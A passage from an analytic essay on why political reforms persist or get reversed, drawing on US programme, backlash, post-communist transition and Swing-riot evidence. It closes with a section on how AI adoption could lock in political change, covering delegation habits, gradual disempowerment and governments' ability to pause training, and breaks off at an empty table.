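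Six cases can show how reforms survive or fail, but not how often. Whether a reform appears to have lasted also depends on when the study ends. The market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain, looked secure when *Reforms at Risk* came out in 2008. That summer a federal court threw out a rule that relied on the market, and by 2012 new restrictions on trading between states had made the permits almost worthless, although sulphur emissions kept falling.

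### How long do federal programmes live?

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked all 2,059 federal programmes that Congress established between 1971 and 2003. They found high rates of cuts, alterations and elimination, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Howell said the study corrects a common belief among scholars that enacted bills are "basically immortal". Programmes changed or ended more often when control of Congress changed parties, and eliminations spiked in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency.

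This is unusually good evidence on how long first arrangements last, because it includes forgotten programmes, but it is weaker evidence on direction and legacy. In 1981, for example, Reagan's budget law merged more than seventy narrow grant programmes into nine broad grants to the states. A count of programme deaths would probably include many of those mergers, although the states kept spending money on similar things with less supervision.

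The effect of party control also fits more than one kind of sequence. If a new majority ends a programme because the programme provoked its voters into organising, the sequence is reactive. But a new majority may also end a programme that it dislikes and that its voters have never heard of. In that case the programme provoked no reaction, and its ending shows only that it was still easy to reverse.

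Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that the political battle over a law continues after it is enacted. An old programme's survival does not show that its loyal beneficiaries protected it. As with Skocpol's associations, if programmes faced a steady risk of ending, some would last a long time even with nothing protecting them. The programmes that ended may also have had loyal beneficiaries.

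### Unpopular, opposed or repealed

Much of the research on American social programmes concerns those that built support for themselves. Medicare is a common example. Patashnik and Zelizer describe President Lyndon Johnson's confidence that older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits, and they judge the programme a tremendous political success. Medicare lasted, but it did not lead to public insurance for everybody else, as some of its sponsors had hoped. It was extended only to disabled people and kidney patients, in 1972.

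Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, argues that this research reflects the period when it was produced. After the Second World War, many Republicans accepted an active federal government, and conservatives did not try to repeal Medicare or challenge its constitutionality. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which extended health insurance to millions of people, by contrast faced ten years of attacks. Patashnik thinks scholars should treat backlash as a basic pattern in politics, no less important than increasing returns.

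He defines a policy backlash broadly, as any change or attempted change that produces widely noticed resistance, whether from voters, protesters or political leaders.

| Reform | Did public opinion turn against it? | Did opponents build a lasting campaign? | Did it lose its place in law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars that would not start until the driver buckled up (1974 models) | Yes | No | Yes, in about a year |
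| Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act (1988) | Yes, among many older people | Only until repeal | Yes, apart from a few provisions |
| Affordable Care Act (2010) | Opinion was divided, then became favourable | Yes, for a decade | Only in parts |
| Same-sex marriage in Iowa (2009) | No lasting fall in support | Yes | No |

Congress and the courts have weakened the Affordable Care Act without repealing it. Scheffler (2024) uses the term "ghosts" for the important provisions they removed or scaled back, some before they took effect. In 2012 the Supreme Court made the expansion of Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes, optional for states. In 2017 Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero, and in 2019 it repealed a tax on expensive employer plans that had never come into force. Scheffler attributes some of these losses to trade-offs between getting the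 law through Congress and making it hard to undo.

Yet a bill to repeal parts of the law failed in the Senate in July 2017 by 49 votes to 51. Polls on the law had mostly been unfavourable or evenly split until that year, when they became favourable in reaction to the threat of repeal. A researcher who checked only whether the act was still in force would miss both the losses and the new support.

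Patashnik measured how common backlash has become by coding 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy that used the word between 1960 and 2019, an average of 32 a year. The most articles appeared in 1964 (171) and 1966 (131), followed by 2017 (102), 2016 (98) and 2019 (67). In the 1960s the articles were mostly about civil rights, but by the 2010s they also covered health care, trade and immigration. The vast majority of the backlashes with a clear ideological direction came from conservatives.

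Patashnik calls the count a rough indicator, and it is very rough. Journalists may have started using the word for disputes they once called something else. An article about backlash also shows only that a reporter noticed resistance, not that the resistance succeeded. Patashnik says that dismantling existing programmes is still difficult, even in a polarised period.

In *Countermobilization*, Patashnik (2023) argues that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, go too far or challenge arrangements that people value. He considers the reaction to Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War, the most tragic case. Hundreds of thousands of formerly enslaved people voted for the first time, and some Black Republicans won public office. White supremacists responded with violence, in what Patashnik calls a reactive sequence. Southern Democrats then introduced poll taxes and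 literacy tests. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

This countermove then became self-reinforcing, because the people it had disenfranchised could no longer vote against it. The Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying the vote on grounds of race, remained in the Constitution but had little effect in the South for decades. In 1965, Congress used its authority under the amendment to pass the Voting Rights Act.

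### The public as a thermostat

Opinion can also move against the direction of a policy without anyone changing their mind. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed a model in which the public behaves like a thermostat. Surveys rarely ask how much a government should spend. They usually ask whether it spends too much or too little, so the answer depends on the gap between what people want and what they have:

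*R* = *P\** − *P*

Here *P\** is the level of policy that the public prefers, *P* is the actual level, and *R* is the demand for more. Suppose people want spending of 100 and the government spends 80. The demand for more is 20. If the government raises spending to 95, the demand falls to 5. A newspaper could report that support for more spending had collapsed, although people still want spending of 100.

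Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, tested the model on American spending on education, the environment, health and welfare. The General Social Survey, a survey of American attitudes, asked about spending in these areas 31 times between 1973 and 2019. For each area they subtracted the percentage of people who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little". They then compared this difference with the money Congress had appropriated since 1976, the size of the economy and the president's party.

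When total social spending rose, public demand for more fell. An extra $100 billion a year, in 2012 dollars, was associated with an estimated drop of about two points in net support for more spending that year. Net support was also about three points lower under Democratic presidents than under Republicans, after allowing for spending. People mostly reacted to total spending rather than to changes within each area, and there was no reliable effect for education.

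Economic growth had the opposite effect. As the country got richer, the level of social spending people wanted rose substantially. Van Hauwaert and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the public wants a fixed amount of spending and pulls policy back to it. The separate effects of growth and spending are hard to estimate precisely because the economy and spending grew almost in step, with a correlation of 0.95.

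The thermostatic pattern is evidence that opinion moves against policy change, but only mildly. This response can slow or stop the change without reversing it. In health, for instance, every survey found more people who thought the government spent too little than who thought it spent too much. After a spending increase, the public still wanted more, but less urgently. Reversal becomes popular only if policy overshoots *P\**, the public's preferred level.

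Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Thermostat*, built 66 new measures of opinion on particular policies and found that the thermostatic model works where the parties regularly take opposite sides. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, explains that people can infer the direction of policy in those areas from who holds the White House. The model fails on issues that don't divide the parties, and on those where people's underlying preferences have shifted. Same-sex marriage looks like an example of such a shift. Gallup found that support rose from 27 per cent of Americans in 1996 to 60 per cent in 2015, while one state after another legalised it.

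### Who turned against gay rights?

Before the Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in 2015, some commentators warned that a decision in favour would cause a surge in anti-gay opinion. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* with online experiments, natural experiments and large surveys. In the online experiments, they showed randomly chosen people material about gains in gay rights and compared their attitudes with those of people who saw other material.

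In *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*, Bishin (2016) found no backlash among the general public or among people one would expect to react badly, including evangelical Christians.

Bishin and colleagues define an opinion backlash as a sharply negative and enduring change in attitudes. An online experiment is good at detecting a sharp change within minutes but can easily miss a slow one. It also measures attitudes rather than turnout, and a campaign can succeed without changing any minds if it gets more of its existing supporters to vote. The surveys help with the first problem, since national support for same-sex marriage kept growing for years, but they help much less with measuring turnout.

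Iowa is the standard example of backlash. In April 2009 its supreme court unanimously legalised same-sex marriage. Iowa's voters decide periodically whether to keep each judge, and in November 2010 they removed all three of the justices on the ballot, with about 55 per cent voting against them. No Iowa justice had lost such a vote since the system began in 1962. Bob Vander Plaats, who had just lost the Republican primary for governor, led the campaign, and national conservative groups paid for much of it. The justices did not campaign. In *Elite-led Mobilization and Gay Rights*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that opposition of this kind comes from anti-gay leaders rather than from a shift in mass opinion.

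Their earlier article, *Elite Mobilization* (2020), had already set out this theory. It holds that leaders who oppose full political inclusion for gay people, most of them white evangelicals, organise against advances in gay rights in the hope of gaining power. This would explain how journalists could report a backlash while support for gay rights was rising.

Patashnik argues that backlashes usually combine pressure from below with leadership from above, and this middle position seems to fit Iowa better. Vander Plaats started the campaign, but he could win only because many Iowans already disliked the ruling. Two years later, a similar campaign against a fourth justice failed. Same-sex marriage stayed legal in Iowa throughout, so a reform can survive a backlash that removes the judges who introduced it from office.

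### When no arrangement lasts

Some political upheavals lead to neither a lasting new institution nor a lasting return to the old one. In *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence* (2015), the political scientist Michael Bernhard examines periods when regimes quickly replace one another. His main example is Germany, which had an emperor until November 1918, a democratic republic until 1933, a dictatorship until 1945 and then four years under occupying armies.

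Bernhard identifies three mechanisms that contribute to chronic instability. The simplest is external shock, such as the two military defeats and the Depression that Germany suffered. Another is a change in the set of political actors. The three parties most committed to the Weimar Republic won 76 per cent of the vote in January 1919 but only 44 per cent in June 1920. The Nazis, who did not yet exist as a party in 1919, won 37 per cent in July 1932. The last is a mismatch between how a regime begins and what it needs to survive. The republic began with a revolution but depended on an army, judges and civil servants who had served the emperor.

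These regimes were first arrangements, and all of them were short-lived, but their legacy was more durable. The drafters of the 1949 constitution had watched parliament bring down one chancellor after another without agreeing on a successor, so they allowed it to remove a chancellor only by electing a new one, a rule still in force. The German case is therefore closer to a reactive sequence than to a self-reinforcing one, although outside shocks caused much of the damage. Bernhard uses one country to show that the theory is plausible, so the study doesn't establish how common such periods are.

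Reforms that did not last are probably more common than the literature on critical junctures suggests. If a critical juncture must have lasting effects, then 1918 counts as one only if some of its effects lasted. Searching for junctures by starting from durable institutions introduces survivorship bias, because it misses the failures.

### Polarisation that feeds itself

Democrats and Republicans in the United States have moved steadily apart for about fifty years, even as majorities changed. In *Madison's Constitution Under Stress*, Pierson and Schickler (2020) ask why this polarisation has not corrected itself, as earlier bouts tended to do. James Madison, who helped write the Constitution, had expected a large and varied country with divided powers to prevent any single faction from dominating.

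According to *Polarization and the Durability of Madisonian Checks and Balances* (2021), interest groups, state parties and the press used to divide each party internally. In 1890, for example, Republican newspapers in different regions disagreed about tariffs and the currency, so Republican voters did not all get the same message. Cable news, talk radio and social media now reach the whole country.

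Interest groups once had only weak ties to the national parties. As one party moves towards a group's position and the other moves away, the group has more to lose from an election, so it joins a side, helps it win and punishes politicians who break ranks. The parties then move further apart, which gives the group even more to lose. State parties have also lost much of their independence. The political scientist Daniel Hopkins found that the share of itemised campaign contributions crossing state lines rose from 31 per cent in 1990 to 68 per cent in 2012. That fits the argument, although cheaper fundraising by telephone and internet would have raised the figure even without polarisation.

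Leonard, Lipsitz and colleagues (2021), in *The nonlinear feedback dynamics of asymmetric political polarization*, put two kinds of feedback into one model. In party self-reinforcement, a party's own extremity pushes it further out, for instance because its leaders back challengers against moderate members. In reflexive partisanship, a party opposes a policy merely because the other side supports it. The equation for the Republicans is:

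τ d*x*<sub>r</sub>/d*t* = tanh(α*x*<sub>r</sub> − γ*x*<sub>d</sub>) − *x*<sub>r</sub> + *b*

Here *x*<sub>r</sub> and *x*<sub>d</sub> are the positions of the Republicans and Democrats in Congress, with zero at the centre and conservative positions positive. The parameter α is the strength of self-reinforcement, γ is the strength of reflexive partisanship, *b* is the party's underlying lean, and the time scale τ sets how fast positions change. The function tanh roughly equals its argument when the argument is small but never exceeds 1, which stops the parties from moving apart without limit. The term −*x*<sub>r</sub> pulls the party back to the centre.

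When γ is zero, the outcome depends on whether α is above or below 1. Leonard and colleagues start both parties 0.3 from the centre with a slight lean of 0.01. Solving the equation shows that each party ends up about 0.10 from the centre if α is 0.9 and about 0.55 if α is 1.1, so a modest increase in feedback leaves the parties more than five times as far apart.

Leonard and colleagues then let the public's policy mood, which responds thermostatically to policy, affect the strength of each party's feedback in their model. Mood swung to the right more often and for longer than to the left, which moved the Republicans away from the center faster in the model. This matches congressional voting records, where Republicans have moved further than Democrats. Reflexive partisanship, in which each party matches the other's moves, fits less well because it shrinks the difference in how far they have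 moved. They concluded that the Republicans had already crossed the threshold and that the Democrats were approaching it.

A sequence of countermoves between parties can therefore be self-reinforcing when measured by the distance between them. The model supports self-reinforcement as the main cause, but only by showing which mechanisms match one country's record since 1959, and others might match it too. *An affinity based opinion dynamics model* (2025) objects that self-reinforcement always produces polarisation, so the model can't explain why the parties came together around the Second World War. This objection is too strong, since the parties do converge when α is 0.9. But the model doesn't explain what would bring α back down, so it can't show how polarisation might end. The 2025 paper adds influence between the parties and a national social norm that changes over time.

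Polarisation has also made particular reforms less secure. In 1965, 70 Republicans in the House voted for the final Medicare bill and 68 voted against it, so a campaign for repeal would have split their party. In March 2010 every House Republican voted against the Affordable Care Act, so none of them had to reverse an earlier vote for the law when the party set out to repeal it.

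## Does faster change last longer, or provoke more resistance?

Congress repealed the Medicare surtax of 1988 within a year and a half, while airline deregulation grew steadily harder to reverse. In both cases, the people who gained from the change organised, invested and adapted to it, which made reversal harder. Meanwhile, the people who lost were finding out what had happened to them, looking for allies and waiting for an election, a court case or another chance to have the matter decided. A government that moves fast is counting on its supporters to entrench themselves before its opponents organise. But speed can also help the opponents, because a sudden loss is easier to notice than a slow one.

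### A race with a calendar

Suppose a government phases out a subsidy. Its opponents can restore the subsidy only at an election, and only if their strength exceeds the difficulty of reversal, measured in the same made-up units. This difficulty rises by 10 units a year if the government moves slowly and by 20 if it moves quickly. The opponents do nothing until they have felt the losses for a while, then gain strength steadily up to a maximum of 100, when everyone who loses from the change has joined. The first election comes in year 4.

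| Pace of reform | When opponents start, and how fast they gain | Cost of reversal in year 4 | Opponents' strength in year 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | After 2 years, 25 a year | 40 | 50 | Reversed |
| Fast | After 2 years, 25 a year | 80 | 50 | Survives |
| Fast | After 1 year, 35 a year | 80 | 100 | Reversed |

The reaction delay is four years in both cases of reversal. Where the reform survives, the opponents never mount an effective countermove, because after year 5 reversing it would take more than they can muster. Doubling the pace saves the reform only if the opponents don't also organise faster.

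Election dates matter too. The fast-organising opponents in the last row would have lost if the elections had come in years 2 and 6. They would have had 35 units when they needed 40, and then 100 when they needed 120. Friedman's urn has no fixed election dates, so drawing from it faster would only bring the same results sooner. In politics, a government can speed up its programme much more easily than it can move an election.

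### Speed or sequence after communism

After 1989 some twenty-five countries in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union began to replace central planning with markets, at very different speeds. Poland was among the fastest. On 1 January 1990 its finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz, freed most prices, cut subsidies and opened up foreign trade. Prices rose by almost 80 per cent that month, but by less than 5 per cent in March. Balcerowicz later defended the pace with the idea of "extraordinary politics", a short period after an old regime falls when people are unusually willing to make sacrifices and parties and lobbies are still too weak to obstruct reform. The American economists David Lipton and Jeffrey Sachs, who advised Poland's new leaders, also wanted the main measures to come all at once, because they expected the reaction delay to be short.

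*The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* explains that gradualists and supporters of a "big bang" both wanted reforms that a later government could not undo. Big bang supporters expected speed to make the reforms hard to reverse. Gradualists wanted to order the reforms so that each one created a group with a reason to support the next.

Dewatripont and Roland (1993), in *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty*, modeled the argument for gradual reform when nobody knows beforehand whether the reforms will succeed. If two measures, such as freeing prices and selling state firms, work well only together, a government that enacts both at once learns quickly whether they work but has much to undo if they don't. A government that starts with one can reverse it fairly easily if it turns out badly. If it turns out well, the people who have gained have a reason to accept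 the other measure, since without it they may lose their gains. In some cases in the model, gradual reform is also harder to reverse later. When both measures are enacted at once, investors who are unsure of the outcome may wait, and a reform in which few people have invested is easy to abandon.

Winning votes for a reform does not ensure that it will last. Dewatripont and Roland (1991), in *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy in the Transition*, showed that a government in control of the agenda can get majority approval for plans that leave the majority worse off over time. Suppose it needs votes from two of three equal groups of workers: steelworkers, miners and shipbuilders. It asks the steelworkers and miners to approve closing the shipyards, and warns the miners that if they refuse, it will close the mines instead with the shipbuilders' support. The miners agree. Later the government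 closes the mines anyway, with votes from steelworkers and from former shipbuilders who no longer want to pay for the mines' subsidy. Each vote was fair, but the shipbuilders and miners now both have a grievance, and together they make up two-thirds of the electorate.

### The winners who stopped halfway

Much of this debate assumed that resistance would come from the people reform hurt. Economists expected living standards to follow a J-curve, falling before they rose, and thought an election during the decline would remove the reformers and end their reforms. The usual advice was to shield the government from voters until the gains arrived.

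Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, checked this against the record and found almost the reverse. By the end of 1995, the countries that had reformed most had changed their chief executive between three and four times on average, and the slow reformers once at most. Voters did punish reformers, replacing a reform government with more moderate parties in six of the eleven countries in the two most reformed groups. But the reforms stayed in place. The World Bank scored each country's liberalisation from 0 to 1, and between 1989 and 1994 scores fell only in Slovakia and Bulgaria, each time from 0.9 to 0.8. In Hungary and Lithuania, socialist parties that had won elections imposed tough stabilisation programmes of their own.

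Hellman argued that the earliest and biggest winners from reform did the most to stall it. They profited from gaps between the reformed and unreformed parts of the economy. Where a government freed foreign trade but kept domestic prices low, a manager could buy oil at the state price and sell it abroad at the world price. If the state price was a tenth of the world price, nine-tenths of every sale was profit, and freeing domestic prices would have wiped it out. Bankers who earned high returns from inflation opposed stabilising the currency, and local officials with a share in a monopoly kept new firms out of its market. These winners had welcomed the first reforms and did not want to return to central planning, but they did not want further reform either.

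The winners were few and rich, so they could organise easily. They also didn't have to wait for an election, because a reform programme consists of many separate decisions and they could lobby against each one that threatened them.

If Hellman is right, half-reformed economies should show the largest gains for a few people and the largest losses for everyone else. Leaving out countries at war, the figures fit:

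| Extent of reform | Output in 1994 as a share of 1989 | Rise in inequality (Gini coefficient), 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83% | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57% | 53% |
| Slow | 72% | 30% |

The richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points in Russia, compared with an average of 2.8 points in the advanced group.

These are averages for small groups of countries, and Hellman does not claim that they establish cause. Most of the advanced reformers were closer to western Europe and had better prospects of joining the European Union, which would have helped them whatever their governments did. The groups are also an inexact measure of speed. All the countries started at about the same time, so those that had gone furthest by 1994 had usually gone fastest. But the advanced group includes Hungary, which had deliberately chosen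 to reform gradually, building on changes made in the communist period.

Under this theory, the effect of speed depends on how broad the reform is. A broad reform leaves fewer gaps to exploit, so the early winners have less to defend. A fast but narrow reform can entrench its beneficiaries within months and then stop. The half-reformed economy then lasts because it reinforces itself, but progress toward further reform does not. To predict whether reform will continue, one needs to know what its beneficiaries would lose from the next step, as well as how many there are.

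Hellman's remedy was to give the losers more of a say. Across the region, reform had gone further where citizens had more political rights (a correlation of 0.78) and where governing coalitions included more parties (0.72). Politicians who face competitive elections have more trouble reserving the gains for a few allies.

### Did fast reformers turn back more often?

Hellman's scores cover only about five years. In *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, Slantchev (2005) tested the two theories against each other on 25 former communist countries and also found that the losers did not endanger reform. Democracies did at least as well as other regimes even when unemployment was high. Slantchev judged reform by inflation and economic growth, which also depend on many other things, but a separate test using direct ratings of reform gave similar results.

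Reversals became more common in later data. Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of economic reform*, counted every fall in a country's average reform score, and by that standard 12 of 25 countries went backwards at some point. They estimated how reforms and reversals had affected growth, then simulated an average country. Under a big bang, its score rose from 1, a planned economy, to 4.3, a market economy, in four years, and under gradual reform in nine. In some runs a reversal in the third year took the score back to 2. Compounding their average growth rates gives the size of the economy after five years, as a percentage of its size at the start:

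| | No reversal | Reversal in the third year |
|---|---|---|
| Big bang | 74 | 49 |
| Gradual reform | 72 | 66 |

Fast reform gains a little output over the whole transition if it isn't reversed, and loses a lot if it is. Gradual reform produces more in total once the chance of a reversal passes roughly 26 to 31 per cent, depending on when the reversal comes. But voters who look only at whether the economy is growing might re-elect a government that reforms fast and vote out one that reforms gradually, because without a reversal, growth returns in the fourth year under fast reform and in the fifth under gradual reform.

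The simulation assumes that fast and slow reforms run the same risk of reversal, but Balcerowicz and the gradualists disagreed about whether they do. On the five-year figures, if fast reform ran only half the risk, the level of risk at which slow reform becomes the better choice would triple, from about 11 per cent to about 33.

None of these studies compares how often fast and slow reformers turned back, but Poland, which moved quickly, and Hungary, which did not, allow a rough comparison. Székely and Ward-Warmedinger (2018), in *Reform Reversal in Former Transition Economies (FTEs) of the European Union*, describe both as former star performers that later reversed central reforms. In pensions, for example, Hungary began directing part of workers' contributions into private funds in 1998, and Poland did the same in 1999. Hungary moved almost all of the savings back to the state in 2011,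 and Poland took about half of its funds' assets in 2014. The reversals came about thirteen years after the reforms in Hungary and fifteen in Poland, far longer than any single government's time in office.

Although millions of people had accounts by then, which should have made reversal harder, the funds had also grown large enough to be worth taking, and both governments were short of money after the financial crisis. Investment makes reversal harder when a later government would have to destroy it or pay for it, but savings that a government can transfer to itself make reversal more tempting as they grow.

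Székely and Ward-Warmedinger offer another explanation, which does concern speed. These countries adopted the best Western institutions within a few years, while the social norms that sustain such institutions grow slowly. Some institutions then lost their legal basis, and others kept it but stopped working as intended. European Union law could often prevent the legal changes but did much less to prevent the changes in behaviour. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because the clearest sign of a weak norm is that people let the institution fail.

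Most countries neither completed nor reversed their reforms. The EBRD, the development bank whose scores many of these studies use, reports in its *Transition Report 2013* (2013) that reform had stalled in most of the region by the mid-2000s and that support for markets fell in 15 countries after the financial crisis. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, finds that early and rapid reformers had shorter recessions and were better off after 25 years than gradual ones. This supports speed as economic policy but is little evidence that fast reforms last, since Poland prospered and still took back half the pension savings.

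### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Unlike Polish voters, who could remove the government that had freed their prices, farm labourers in England in 1830 had no vote, and no government had ordered the change that hurt them. Many of them threshed grain in winter, beating it loose from the husks, which could bring in up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle had invented a threshing machine in 1786, but it was expensive and unreliable at first and spread quickly only after 1810. A horse-driven machine needed about a fifth of the labour of hand threshing, and a water-driven one about a tenth.

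In August 1830, after bad weather and a poor harvest, labourers in Kent began to break threshing machines. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 riots, arson attacks and other incidents in 45 counties, many in the name of an imaginary Captain Swing. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used farm advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and a set of agricultural surveys to identify parishes with threshers. Among 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent where they found no machine and 26.1 per cent where they found one. Machines might have been more common in places that were already restless, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Only wheat was worth threshing by machine, and farmers avoided sowing it on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil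 had fewer machines and fewer riots, although they had been no calmer than the others before 1830.

By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, against fewer than 0.4 in a simple comparison. The larger number looks implausible, since 86 per cent of parishes had no riot at all, and it is probably too high because most machines never appeared in print. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshers, only 36 had an advertisement that mentioned one. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect of a single machine is nearer 0.7 riots. With or without this adjustment, the soil evidence makes it hard to argue that the machines were incidental.

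The rioters had some success, at least for a time, even though the army put down the revolt, the courts passed 252 death sentences, and the authorities hanged 19 men and transported nearly 500 to Australia. An earlier working paper by the same economists, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas. The 2020 article omits this result, which therefore deserves less confidence than their other findings. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in their 1969 history of the revolt, also judged that threshing machines did not soon return on the old scale. But steam threshers were common by the second half of the century, so the riots delayed the technology without stopping it.

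The machines stood in barns and broke easily, which helped the rioters. Many farmers also had little reason to defend the machines, since the farmers paid a local tax to support the men the machines had put out of work. The gains were narrow, and the change was easy to reverse.

The riots also changed national politics, in a direction few rioters would have chosen. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that voters who lived near the disturbances were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The Great Reform Act followed in 1832 and gave the vote to more middle-class men, but most farm labourers could not vote until 1884. In 1834 the reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law that made it harder for able-bodied labourers to get help outside a workhouse.

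The reaction came about twenty years after the machines began to spread quickly in 1810. The outbreak was a conjuncture, in which slowly accumulating losses coincided with a bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. A faster spread might have provoked a revolt sooner, but Caprettini and Voth compare places that had the machines with places that didn't, so they can't show whether pace had its own effect.

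### Robots and the radical right

Workers who lose out to machines today can usually vote. In a 2021 paper, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A worker's current job is a misleading measure of exposure to automation, because someone replaced by a robot may now drive a van. They therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the labour market before automation, and combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for their views on immigration and their sense of losing status.

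Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if exposure to robots had not grown in the years before. Donald Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, out of nearly 14 million, so a small effect of robots, or of almost anything else, would have been enough to change the result. The calculation also assumes that both campaigns would have gone exactly as they did without the robots.

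The reaction helped to change who governed, but firms went on installing robots. The parties that gained from the discontent talked mostly about immigration, trade and the European Union, and few of their voters had a chance to vote on automation. By contrast, the Swing rioters, who had no vote, attacked threshing machines directly.

### When does speed help?

The evidence indicates that faster change is more likely to last when many people gain from it and it is costly to reverse. It is more likely to provoke resistance when the losses are concentrated, visible, and fall on people who can still act against it.

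Threshing fits the second half of this well. The losses fell on one occupation, in one season, and in the same villages as the machines. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes close to an industrial town, where a labourer could leave for other work. It was markedly stronger where landlords had already enclosed the common land on which poor families kept a cow. These comparisons rest on simple correlations, because the soil method is too weak to use when the parishes are split in half.

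Post-communist reform gives more mixed support. Campos and Horvath (2012), in *On the reversibility of structural reforms*, found that foreign investment made governments less likely to reverse privatisation, as one would expect if investors make reversal harder. They also found that strikes made governments more likely to reverse the freeing of prices. Strikes are one way for people hurt by reform to resist it. But in the early 1990s, millions of people hurt by reform voted out the governments responsible without undoing most of the reforms. The governments they elected had no attractive alternative to return to, and several wanted to join the European Union.

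An arrangement can last without widely shared gains. In Hellman's account, the winners were a small minority, but they kept economies half-reformed for years because they could block further reform. Widely shared gains seem to matter more for whether change continues in the same direction than for whether the first arrangement survives.

Galiani, Torre and Torrens, who modelled the choice, warn that it is risky for a government to make reversal as expensive as possible from the start, because a reform can set off a reversal whose costs outweigh everything the reform achieved. A high cost of reversal deters some opponents, but if others reverse the reform anyway, the whole country bears that cost. In Merlevede and Schoors's simulation, this cost is the difference between an economy at 74 per cent of its old size and one at 49 per cent.

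## What could make AI-driven political change self-reinforcing?

AI can change who holds power, as when a company funds election campaigns with its AI profits. It can change what states can do, as when police become able to search a city's cameras for one face. It can also change the rules that govern AI itself, as when a government allows or forbids the training of larger models.

Changes like these could last for two different reasons. People might adapt to them until going back is too difficult, as Americans did with employer-provided health insurance. Or the people who object might lose the means to oppose them, as Black voters in Louisiana did around 1900. Writers on AI often call both "lock-in".

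### Handing over the work

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models how people form habits of using AI. Some users question each answer and accept it only after working through the reasons. Others accept answers unless an error is obvious. A person's habit depends on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. A user who starts to delegate more may catch a bad mistake and go back to checking. But in what Hila calls throughput lock-in, a user who mainly wants to get through more work checks little, so finds few errors and keeps trusting the system.

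People who use AI can face a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all of them checked its work but each does better by not checking. Suppose ten officials in a ministry each write a brief with AI. Checking a brief takes its author three hours and saves each of the ten, including the author, an hour of fixing mistakes later. An official who checks therefore spends three hours to save one of their own. If nobody checks, each official loses ten hours, and if everybody does, each spends three. Hila thinks shared standards and institutional rules can get people out of this trap. For example, the ministry could refuse to send a minister any unchecked brief.

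The paper is theoretical and has no data, and the dilemma alone explains only why the officials don't go back to checking, not why going back would get harder every year. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that could make it harder, called anticipatory disinvestment. People who expect AI to take over a task stop training for it, and employers stop training them. Fewer people can then do the task, which is a further reason to give it to AI. A ministry that stopped checking its briefs in 2026 might find in 2036 that nobody on the staff knew how. This is a utilitarian loop driven by what Arthur called adaptive expectations.

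Competition can add a functional loop. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that don't. They expect states that leave defence and economic planning to people to fall behind states that use AI. Each organisation that hands over more control puts its rivals under more pressure to do the same. An agreement among rivals could break this loop, as could a failure bad enough to make delegation look riskier than human control.

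### Could a government still stop?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later wanted to. Barnett wants governments to keep the option of halting the training of more powerful models, and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

Part of the danger is that AI could become politically harder to restrain as it becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life. People can then see more easily what they would lose, and those who like their AI assistants or hope for medical breakthroughs may oppose restraint. Barnett concedes that the public could instead come to support restraint if AI takes people's jobs or malicious users do harm with it.

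A ministry that depends on an AI model has a strong reason to defend keeping that model, but a much weaker reason to defend the development of ever more capable systems. Barnett's plan, for example, would forbid very large training runs but let people go on using existing models. A ministry that relied on last year's model would lose nothing when such a pause began.

Investors have a reason to defend the current direction of AI development. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects, much of it on data centres, and Barnett notes that such large investments are made on the assumption that models will keep improving. Past spending doesn't commit companies permanently, because AI chips go out of date within several years, and a company that stopped buying them would soon have little investment left to protect. But while companies keep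 buying chips, their latest purchases will not yet have earned back their cost, so a pause would hurt investors whenever it came.

According to Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), a study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network found that 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. That is about half a per cent of what the four American companies spent in one year, but a government doesn't need a very expensive system to watch its opponents.

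Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make restraint harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
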